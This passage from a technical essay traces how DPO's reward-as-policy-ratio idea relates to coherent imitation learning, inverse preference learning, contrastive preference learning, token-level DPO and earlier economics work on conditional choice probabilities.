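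Gopalan and colleagues object that this equivalence assumes a policy that can assign any probabilities to responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards can match only a small part of the possible rewards. If the true reward lies outside that part, DPO finds the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. The measure of closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

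Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and picks them with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best, less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and people usually prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$.

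With $\beta = 10$ and only those comparisons, $\theta$ would end at 0.1. The probability of the best response would fall from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward from 2 to 1.97. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards, with the same policy and $\beta$, would set $\theta$ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 2.02. It can't do worse than the reference policy, because staying at that policy incurs no KL penalty.

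A separate reward model can therefore be useful even when only the policy is needed. It can learn from a few comparisons that the second response is best, even though the policy can't represent all three rewards. Reinforcement learning can then find the best policy available. But a reward model also has limited capacity and can introduce its own errors.

The example proves that the failure is possible, but its policy has only one parameter, so it gives little evidence of how often the failure happens in a model with billions. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted reward can move outside the set of rewards the policy can express. They report that AuxDPO consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences when they fine-tuned language models.

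### The original results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. They had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Both figures are win rates against the human summaries, so they don't measure how often DPO would beat PPO directly. The results showed that DPO could compete with PPO, a much more complicated procedure, but not that it would do so on larger models or harder tasks.

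### Turning a cloned policy into a reward

Another paper from May 2023, the month in which DPO appeared, also used a log-ratio of policies as a reward. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start with demonstrations instead of preferences. Their method, CSIL, has three steps:

1. Train a policy $q$ on the demonstrations by behavioral cloning, with a penalty that keeps it close to a prior policy $p$ where there is no data. The prior picks all actions with equal probability.
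2. Define the reward $\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\big(\log q(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\big)$.
3. Improve the cloned policy by reinforcement learning on this reward, with a temperature $\beta$ lower than $\alpha$.

Watson and colleagues derive the reward by inverting the optimal policy, as DPO does, but they keep the next-state term:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

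With a single step, this is DPO's formula. With many steps, the log-ratio is a shaped version of the true reward and has the same optimal policy in the original environment. They call the reward "coherent" because the cloned policy is already optimal for it, but they do not claim to recover the expert's true reward.

Because the prior is uniform, the coherent reward is the log-policy from the previous section, scaled by $\alpha$ and with a constant added. An agent trained on the exact log-policy repeats the expert's action probabilities. Reinforcement learning can still improve on cloning because of the states that the demonstrations miss. In those states, the cloned policy should fall back on the prior, which makes the reward 0 for every action. In demonstrated states, the expert's actions earn a positive reward and unlikely actions earn a negative one.

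If a cloned policy picks the first of two actions 90% of the time in a demonstrated state, the rewards with $\alpha = 1$ are 0.588 for the first action and −1.609 for the second. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of acting once in this state is 0, the same as in an unfamiliar state, so an agent that has strayed has no reason to return. At a temperature of 0.5, the soft value rises to 0.247 but stays at 0 in the unfamiliar state. The lower temperature therefore gives the agent a reason to return to familiar states, which a cloned driving policy lacks when it drifts towards the kerb.

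All this depends on the network's predictions returning to the prior away from the data. Watson and colleagues found that ordinary policy networks tend to pick extreme actions there, which would make the reward meaningless. They use a network whose last layer has periodic activation functions, which returns its predictions to the prior in unfamiliar states. They also found that a uniform reference policy made the improved policies diverge, so in practice the reinforcement-learning step penalises departures from the cloned policy instead. The cloned policy then acts much like DPO's reference policy.

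DPO's policy and its implicit reward change together until training ends. CSIL, by Watson and colleagues, stores the cloned policy as a reward and then trains a policy that moves away from the cloned one. It can also refine the stored reward on data from the environment, lowering it on the learner's actions and raising it on the expert's. The refined reward has its own parameters and is close to a separate reward model, though one that cloning has already trained.

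### Results with coherent rewards

Watson and colleagues first used small tasks with known dynamics, in which no neural network could cause errors. One had many starting states and four goals ("dense"), and the other had one starting state, one goal and one forbidden state ("sparse"). They trained every method without wind and then tested the policies with and without a random wind that pushed the agent around:

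| Task | Expert | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | CSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Dense, with wind | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sparse | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| Sparse, with wind | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

The differences between CSIL and GAIL are small. The clearest result is on the sparse task with wind, where cloning and IQ-Learn nearly always failed once the wind blew the agent off the demonstrated path.

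On the standard simulated walking robots, CSIL roughly matched the best of the other methods. It had a clearer advantage on tasks with a simulated hand, where IQ-Learn and the adversarial methods were unstable and CSIL matched or beat cloning. Starting IQ-Learn from a cloned policy didn't help for long, because IQ-Learn's reward started out random and training on it quickly erased the cloned behavior.

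The coherent reward is usually positive, so in tasks that end on success, an agent can earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing. For these tasks, Watson and colleagues subtract an upper bound to make every reward negative. In an ablation, this version matched or beat a constant negative reward, especially with few demonstrations, so the log-ratio provides useful information beyond an incentive to finish quickly. With camera images as input, CSIL solved the simpler manipulation tasks, but neither it nor the cloned policy could fit a nut onto a peg.

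In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied CSIL++, an improved version of CSIL, to π0.5, a large robot-control model from Physical Intelligence. Reinforcement learning on the whole model would take too much compute, so they froze it, trained a small policy alongside it and had the robot carry out the average of the two models' actions. The small policy supplied the coherent reward.

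CSIL++ reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated manipulation tasks. Its largest gain was on Threading, a precise insertion task, where success rose from 14% to 92%. It made little progress on the sixth task, Nut Assembly, but every other method did worse there than the original model. ResFit, the strongest competitor, did better than CSIL++ on one task.

The most informative comparison is between CSIL++ and a reinforcement-learning baseline with the same small policy, pretraining and initial data, but a reward of −1 per step and no penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. On Threading, the results imply that success rates averaged over all of training were about 3% for the baseline and 79% for CSIL++. Because the two methods differed in both reward and penalty, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

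Scherer and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to push a cube along a marked track. CSIL++ succeeded almost every time after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice. The original model, when trained on 50,000 more steps of expert demonstrations instead, succeeded only about half the time. This was a single task where quick corrections help, which favours learning from practice. The method also copies the demonstrator's flaws. If the expert hesitates before each movement, the cloned policy makes hesitation likely, and the coherent reward then reinforces it.

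## Learning from preferences over multi-step behaviour

DPO can leave out the soft value because both responses to a prompt start in the same state and the episode ends after one action. Someone comparing two clips of a robot judges whole sequences of actions, and the clips may start and stop anywhere. If people compare total rewards, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(\tau_w \succ \tau_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_w} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_l} r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

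where $\tau_w$ is the preferred segment of behaviour and $\tau_l$ the other. Each reward now includes the value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

### When the value terms cancel

If transitions are deterministic and $\gamma = 1$, the value subtracted at one step is the value added at the next. Over a segment of $T$ steps, only the first and last values remain:

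$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_0) - V(s_T).$$

$V(s_0)$ cancels when both segments start in the same state, and $V(s_T)$ is 0 when both run to the end of the episode. If both conditions hold, the preference depends only on the summed log-ratios, and DPO's loss applies unchanged.

Random transitions add a luck term, $V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$, at every step. This term averages to zero, but ignoring it still biases the predicted preferences because the logistic function is not linear. If people discount later steps by the same $\gamma$, the values of intermediate states still cancel. If they weigh all steps equally while $\gamma$ is below 1, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of each intermediate state's value remains.

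The two-state example shows the size of these errors. With the same Q-values, but with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, states 1 and 2 have values of 1.620 and 0.693, and the reward for a is 1.307. The other rewards stay the same.

| Segments compared | Difference in total reward | Difference in summed log-ratios | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
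| a then c, against b | 1.405 | 1.405 | 0 |
| a alone, against b | 0.307 | 1 | −0.693 |
| b in state 1, against c in state 2 | −0.099 | −1.026 | 0.927 |
| a then c, against a that ended the episode | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.693 |

The last row assumes that action a reaches state 2 only half the time. The other rows use the original transitions.

In the second row, the clip of action a stops before the agent can benefit from reaching state 2. People comparing total rewards would pick this clip 58% of the time, but the correct policy's log-ratios predict 73%. Fitting a policy to these choices with DPO's loss would therefore lower the probability of a from 73% to 58%.

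### Keeping the Q-function

Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh avoid the problem by keeping the value terms. Their method, *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL), puts the inverse Bellman operator into the preference loss:

$$\min_Q \; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_w}\hat r - \sum_{\tau_l}\hat r\Big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r^2\big], \qquad \hat r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

Segments can start and stop anywhere, because each implicit reward already accounts for the value of the next state. Training repeats three steps:

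1. Adjust Q to reduce the loss.
2. Update a separate value network with the rule of an existing offline reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Train a policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high $Q - V$.

The penalty on squared rewards is necessary because the preference term does not determine the level of the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward does not change any comparison between segments of equal length, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises every Q-value by 100, so the Q-values can keep growing during training. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score fell from 74 to 10 on one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 58 to 14 on a can-moving task.

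If the underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm converges, inverse preference learning (IPL) with a table of Q-values and a suitable penalty provably converges to the optimal policy for the reward that a separate reward model would learn from the same penalised loss. In practice, IPL uses the recorded next state in place of an average over possible next states, so chance outcomes can still bias it when the environment is random.

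The main experiments used eight datasets of simulated robots, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with a method that trains a separate reward model, using the same offline algorithm for both. They count IPL as equal or better on six of the eight datasets, treating scores within 5% of each other as equal. IPL's average was higher on only two, and it was clearly lower on one Hopper dataset (75 versus 103) and one for the two-legged Walker (60 versus 69). IPL's scores varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 versus 8.2.

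Removing the reward network saved about 20% of the parameters. The saving mattered more when the researchers limited both methods to about 14,000 parameters. At that size, the reward model fitted the preferences poorly, and it needed more than twice as many parameters to begin matching IPL.

IPL still trains a value network and a policy alongside Q. Its implicit reward changes whenever Q or the value network does. Hejna and Sadigh call this a core limitation and say it sometimes makes training less stable than it would be with a fixed reward.

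### Comparing regret instead of reward

Another way to deal with the leftover values is to question whether people compare total rewards. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips. Both clips have a total reward of 0, yet most people would prefer the one in which the robot moves towards the goal. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) therefore adopts an earlier proposal by Knox and colleagues that people compare regret, which is how much worse each action was than acting optimally.

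The negative of regret is the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning equals $\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$ for the optimal policy, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Substituting this into the preference model gives the loss of contrastive preference learning (CPL):

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_w}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\tau_l}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

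CPL has no value terms, so it needs neither a shared start nor complete trajectories. Luck does not affect the comparison either, because the regret of an action does not depend on what happened next. A version of CPL with a reference policy uses log-ratios instead of log-probabilities, and Hejna and colleagues describe this version as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. If people compared regret relative to that reference policy, their preferences would follow the log-ratio column in the table above exactly. With a single step and a shared prompt, regret and reward predict the same preferences, so the choice between them does not matter for DPO.

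Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from people whose preferences follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy for those people's reward. But the only reward CPL yields is the log-policy, which does not carry over to new dynamics.

With limited data, the loss can also have many solutions. Suppose a state has three actions and people have compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit perfectly, although the second usually takes an action that nobody has judged. CPL therefore multiplies the sum for the rejected segment by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

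The main test used six simulated manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. Hejna and colleagues trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and took 64-step segments from the recordings. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward model from the preference comparisons and then trained a policy with an offline algorithm.

With a short list of numbers as input and one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and a comparison between every pair of segments, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on another. With images and fewer comparisons, the two were about equal on most tasks. CPL used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

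The researchers labelled these comparisons by regret, using Q-values from a fully trained agent instead of human judgments. The test therefore shows that CPL works when its assumption about preferences holds, but can't show that the assumption is true. In theory, the labels were still fair to P-IQL, because a reward model fitted to them learns an advantage function, which has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

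Hejna and colleagues also used real human preferences, on four datasets of walking robots. The table includes Preference Transformer, which learns a larger reward model:

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

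CPL is clearly the best method on one dataset and the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on the second because the labeller followed a planned set of rules, which may not match the regret model. If so, the result shows how much CPL depends on that model.

CPL also needed extra labelled data when there were only 100 or 500 human comparisons. The researchers first trained another model to predict which of two segments people would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. They do not count this model as a reward model because it scores whole segments instead of single actions. But it serves much of the same purpose, since it generalises from a few human judgements to behaviour that nobody has judged.

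### Tokens as actions

Language models meet all the conditions for the value terms to cancel, even if each token counts as a separate action. The state is the text so far, and choosing a token appends it with certainty. Developers usually don't discount, both responses start from the same prompt, and both end with a stop token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to derive DPO again, one token at a time:

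$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\Big)\Big].$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so this is the ordinary DPO loss, and the new derivation changes only its interpretation. A language model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The optimal policy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also applies a softmax, but to Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat the logits as soft Q-values, up to the scale $\beta$, and include the reference policy's log-probability in the reward.

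They also prove that each token-level reward has exactly one optimal Q-function, even with $\gamma = 1$. The earlier proof needed $\gamma$ below 1. Because generating text only adds tokens, the new proof can start from the final token, where Q depends only on the immediate reward, and work backwards.

DPO's token-level scores have a clear meaning under this interpretation. Rearranging the reward formula gives

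$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

If the only reward comes at the end of the response, every earlier token's score is the change in soft value that the token causes. The score is positive for a token that makes a good answer more likely and negative for one that introduces a mistake. So in theory, comparing whole responses is enough to learn which tokens mattered.

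Comparisons between complete responses do not determine a unique Q-function, because the logits can still contain any state-dependent offset. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the offset does not affect the predicted preferences between complete responses. The comparisons also cannot be used to determine where in a response the reward was earned. Two reward functions that give every response the same total lead to the same preferences, even if one assigns the reward to the first token and the other to the last.

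### Experiments with token-level DPO

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. To test whether DPO assigns credit to individual tokens, they took a correct summary of a post about a salary offer and changed the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model's token scores changed at both errors but little elsewhere. The paper shows only three examples and calls for a large-scale study, so this is weak evidence that the scores are reliable in general.

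The next experiment used search to find better responses. A search guided by token rewards would score a partial response by summing its rewards and adding the value of the state where it stops. The value terms cancel again, so this score equals the partial response's log-probability under the optimal policy, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Searching for the most likely response should therefore work as well as searching with a separate value function.

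Beam search looks for likely responses by keeping several partial ones at each step. On 256 test prompts, using five beams raised the model's win rate, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-preferred ones, by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as exploiting errors in the learned reward. The result fits their theory but does not rule out other explanations, since beam search can also improve models trained without preferences.

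They also use the framework to explain why DPO often makes even preferred responses less likely. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The average implicit reward of the reference policy's own responses starts at 0 and becomes negative as soon as the trained policy changes. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The preferred responses then resemble the reference policy's own, so their average implicit reward should fall too. It did fall in the experiment, although the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened. Without that fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above 0.

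### Credits to imitation learning

*From r to Q\** describes DPO as "a general inverse Q-learning algorithm" and credits several imitation-learning papers for the mathematics. According to the paper, Garg and colleagues were the first in inverse reinforcement learning to use the map between Q-functions and rewards for a fixed policy, and Hejna and Sadigh later applied it to preferences. The paper cites Watson and colleagues' coherent reward for the view of the log-ratio as a shaped reward with the same optimal policy. It also cites *SequenceMatch*, which uses a similar formulation for imitation with language models, and Nachum and colleagues (2017), who used similar derivations for control.

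Rafailov and colleagues distinguish DPO from this earlier work, which they say still needs "an additional loop of reinforcement learning optimization". IPL and Watson and colleagues' method do need this loop, but IQ-Learn does not when it learns offline with discrete actions. Unlike DPO's loss, though, IQ-Learn's still includes the value of the next state.

### Testing logits as Q-values

If a language model's logits were good Q-values, ordinary Q-learning could start from them. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, argue that this works badly. Suppose every reward is zero, so the reference policy is already optimal and training should change nothing. At the reference model's logits, the squared Bellman error at each step is

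$$\beta^2\big(\gamma\,v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s') - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big)^2,$$

where $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Nothing in the model's earlier training kept $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ consistent from one token to the next. If it rises from 20 to 25 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the error is 0.25, and Q-learning would change the logits to remove it. This could move the policy away from the reference for no benefit.

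Clavier and colleagues fix this by learning only the change from the reference logits, $\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the matching change in value. Both start at zero, so a reward of zero causes no update. Their correction supports the view that a model's logits give a sensible policy but contain an arbitrary offset in each state.

Direct Q-function optimization learns the offset with a separate value network. In *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) define $Q(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$, where the language model provides the first term and the value network provides the second. They train both networks on responses with known rewards and report better results than earlier methods on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They also report a further gain from rewarding intermediate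 steps.

The offset does not affect the ranking of unfinished responses to the same prompt. If rewards come only at the end, the summed token scores of a partial response equal $V(s_t) - V(s_0)$, and $V(s_0)$ is the same for every candidate. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to generate several partial responses, drop those with low DPO scores and extend the rest. The paper compares this method with best-of-N sampling, which completes every response before choosing the one with the highest reward.

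With the same amount of computation, TreeBoN won 65% of comparisons on TutorEval and around 60% on other datasets. Ordinary reward models were poor guides to partial responses, probably because developers train them on complete ones. The results suggest that DPO's token scores help predict how a response will turn out. But Qiu and colleagues got their best results by giving the token scores different weights, whereas the derivation weights them equally.

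## Whether imitation learning already did without a reward model

Behavioral cloning has never needed a reward model, so in one sense the answer is plainly yes. A stronger claim is that imitation learning already trained with a formula for the reward in place of a reward network, as DPO does. DPO combines four steps, and each has its own history:

1. Write the policy that is optimal for a given reward, with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, as a formula.
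2. Solve that formula for the reward.
3. Put the resulting expression into the training loss where a reward model's output would have gone.
4. Compare two responses to the same prompt, so that the normaliser cancels.

### The formula for the optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues do not claim the formula as their own. They cite Peters and Schaal (2007) and Peng and colleagues (2019), who worked on control, and Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023), who worked on language models. So language-model researchers already had the formula. Rafailov and colleagues add, citing the two language-model papers, that estimating the normaliser $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, "which makes this representation hard to utilize in practice".

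The formula is the softmax over Q-values when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Garg and colleagues credit it to Brian Ziebart (2010) and to Bloem and Bambos (2014). The economist John Rust had used the same choice rule by 1987 to model when Harold Zurcher, who looked after a fleet of buses, replaced their engines.

### Values from choice probabilities

Economists also solved the formula backwards first. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, wanted to escape the same nested loop that later slowed inverse reinforcement learning. Most earlier studies worked out the value of each option by reasoning back from the last period of a person's life, and repeated the whole calculation every time the estimation routine tried new preferences. Hotz and Miller noticed that people's choices already reveal much of the answer. With the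 standard shock distribution,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

If owners keep a machine of a certain age 80% of the time and sell it 20% of the time, keeping it is worth $\log 4 = 1.386$ more than selling it. Hotz and Miller prove that choice probabilities also determine value differences for other shock distributions, but the formula is no longer a simple log-ratio.

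To recover each option's value from the differences between them, we need to know the value of one option. In their worked example, a couple decides when to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so its value is the discounted utility of the children they already have, plus a constant. The value of waiting can then be calculated from the probability that such couples choose sterilisation one period later, without working backward from the end of life.

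Suppose that selling the machine gives a reward of 0 and ends the problem, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that owners who keep the machine this year sell it next year half the time. Keeping it this year has a Q-value of 1.386. Next year's soft value is $0 - \log 0.5 = 0.693$. The reward for keeping it this year is therefore $1.386 - 0.9 \times 0.693 = 0.762$.

The last subtraction is the inverse soft Bellman operator, but Hotz and Miller did not use it that way. They assumed a utility formula with unknown parameters, such as how much couples value children and consumption, and estimated those parameters from the choice probabilities. This removed the inner loop but kept an explicit model of utility. Their data came from married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, who could use no contraception, a temporary method or sterilisation.

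The whole reward formula appears in *Hotz-Miller approach*, an undated Caltech lecture note that attributes the argument to a 2005 paper by Bajari and Hong. It uses an anchor action with a utility of 0 in every state, and then computes every utility as

$$u(x,d) = V(d;x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x,d}\Big[\log\sum_{d'}\exp V(d';x')\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the state, $d$ the action, $\beta$ the discount factor and $V(d;x)$ the soft Q-function. Apart from the notation, this is the operator in IQ-Learn, which came out 16 years after Bajari and Hong's paper.

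Even the $-\log\pi$ term in IQ-Learn's fixed-policy operator has a counterpart in Hotz and Miller's example, where the average shock for the chosen option is a constant minus the logarithm of its probability. Someone who picks an unlikely option has probably received a large shock in its favour. If shocks average zero, an option that people choose 1% of the time has an average shock of 4.6 when chosen. Garg and colleagues add the same quantity in their operator and call it entropy.

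Kang makes a similar point about AIRL. After ideal training, AIRL's discriminator gives the expert's log-policy. Hotz and Miller's inversion gets the same information from choice frequencies without adversarial training.

Economists lacked a convenient way to train large models. Hotz and Miller's approach needs estimates of the transition probabilities, and Kang explains that the data required grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) used recorded next states instead of estimating these probabilities. In one of their two methods, each round fits a new value function by regression, using the previous round's estimate for the value of the next state. According to Kang, none of these classical methods gives a single loss whose minimum is the true Q-function. IQ-Learn has a single loss, but its minimum depends on the penalty.

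Hotz and Miller also anticipated the problem of changed dynamics. They write that predicting how people would behave under a new regime requires computing the optimal decisions again, unless another group already behaves as those people would under that regime.

### Costs from values in control

In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) recover an expert's policy, value function and cost function. They say that most earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms recovered only the policy.

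In a linearly solvable MDP, the agent chooses the probabilities $\pi(s' \mid s)$ of the next state directly. Each step costs $q(s)$, which depends only on the state, plus the KL divergence from the passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, which describe how the system would move if left alone. If $v(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from $s$ onwards, then without discounting

$$\pi(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}}{\sum_{s''}p(s'' \mid s)\,e^{-v(s'')}}, \qquad q(s) = v(s) + \log\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}.$$

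The left-hand equation has the same form as DPO's optimal policy, with the passive dynamics as the reference policy and $-v(s')$ as the reward. The right-hand equation computes the cost from the value function, much as IQ-Learn computes a reward from Q.

Suppose the system would move to either of two states with equal probability without control, and the expert steers it to the first 80% of the time. The second state must then have a $v$ that is 1.386 higher. Because $v$ depends on the state and not on the action that led there, comparisons made from different starting points must be consistent, and enough of them determine the cost. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore describe the cost and value functions as "uniquely defined given the policy". AIRL's state-only reward removes the ambiguity for much the same reason.

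However, this method applies to a narrower class of problems. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) identify the key restriction: the controls must act in the same subspace as the noise. An agent can only push the system in directions in which random disturbances also push it. The control cost is also fixed in advance, so the method can't discover that an expert dislikes one particular manoeuvre. IQ-Learn allows any reward over states and actions, which is why the ambiguity in its recovered rewards remains.

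### Training on the formula

Calculating a reward from a value function after training is different from using the formula for that reward during training. Piot and colleagues used it during training in 2014 with RCAL, which penalised the rewards implied by a classifier's scores. In 2020, ASAF replaced the discriminator with a ratio of two policies. In 2021, IQ-Learn replaced the reward with the inverse soft Bellman operator throughout the inverse reinforcement learning objective.

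Rafailov and colleagues describe the key insight behind DPO as turning "a loss function over reward functions into a loss function over policies". Two years earlier, Garg and colleagues had similarly turned a loss over reward functions into a loss over Q-functions. They started from a loss on demonstrations, whereas DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons.

| Step | Earlier examples | DPO's version |
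|---|---|---|
| Formula for the optimal policy | Rust (1987), with a softmax; Peters and Schaal (2007), as DPO credits them | Reference policy times the exponential of the reward |
| Solving for the reward | Hotz and Miller (1993), value differences; Bajari and Hong (2005), full reward; Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), state costs | Policy log-ratio plus a normaliser |
| Training on the expression | RCAL (2014), as a penalty; ASAF (2020); IQ-Learn (2021) | Log-ratio inside the Bradley-Terry loss |
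| Cancelling the normaliser | Hotz and Miller (1993), two actions in one state | Two responses to one prompt |

### The cancelled normaliser

Hotz and Miller subtract the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state, which cancels the soft value $V(s)$. If the episode ends after one action, Q equals the reward, so their equation becomes DPO's formula with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy. But they use it in the opposite direction, to infer values from observed choice probabilities, whereas DPO fits a policy whose log-ratios would explain people's observed preferences between responses.

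Value terms can also cancel in imitation learning, but the result is less useful. In offline IQ-Learn without a penalty, the value of the next state disappears from the loss, leaving only behavioral cloning. DPO can drop the value terms and still learn from comparisons, which include a response that somebody judged to be worse as well as the kind of good example that an expert demonstration provides.

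Earlier work had also learned from comparisons without fitting a reward. Rafailov and colleagues cite research on dueling bandits, by Yue and colleagues (2012) and others, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. Dudík and colleagues (2015) extended the theory to choices that depend on context. With no reward to define the best policy, they look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy picks each move a third of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can describe those preferences, because rock would need a higher reward than scissors, scissors than paper, and paper than rock. Unlike DPO, which works from a fixed set of comparisons, a dueling bandit chooses its comparisons as it learns.

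Rafailov and colleagues say that preference-based methods for tasks with many steps "generally" estimate a scoring function before optimising it. One of the five papers they cite for this, by Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014), may be an exception. Its title describes "evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm", which sounds like comparing whole policies with each other without a scoring function.

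In 2023, the year DPO appeared, Hejna and Sadigh put the inverse Bellman operator into the Bradley-Terry loss in *Inverse Preference Learning*. They were working with robots and reached DPO's third step from imitation learning. They could not use the fourth step because their video clips could start and stop anywhere.

### Who credited whom

Garg and colleagues acknowledge two predecessors with an inverse Bellman operator "similar to our own". One is Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 paper, and the other is the paper in which Piot and colleagues matched imitation learning to inverse reinforcement learning. Matthieu Geist co-wrote both that paper and IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn cites no work in economics.

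DPO's 51 references don't include GAIL, SQIL or IQ-Learn, although Stefano Ermon co-wrote GAIL, IQ-Learn and DPO. Hotz and Miller are also missing, though the list includes older work on choice by Bradley and Terry, Plackett, and Luce. The nearest thing to a link is Sergey Levine's 2018 review of control as probabilistic inference, which Rafailov and colleagues cite when they discuss why PPO can be unstable, not when they derive their loss.

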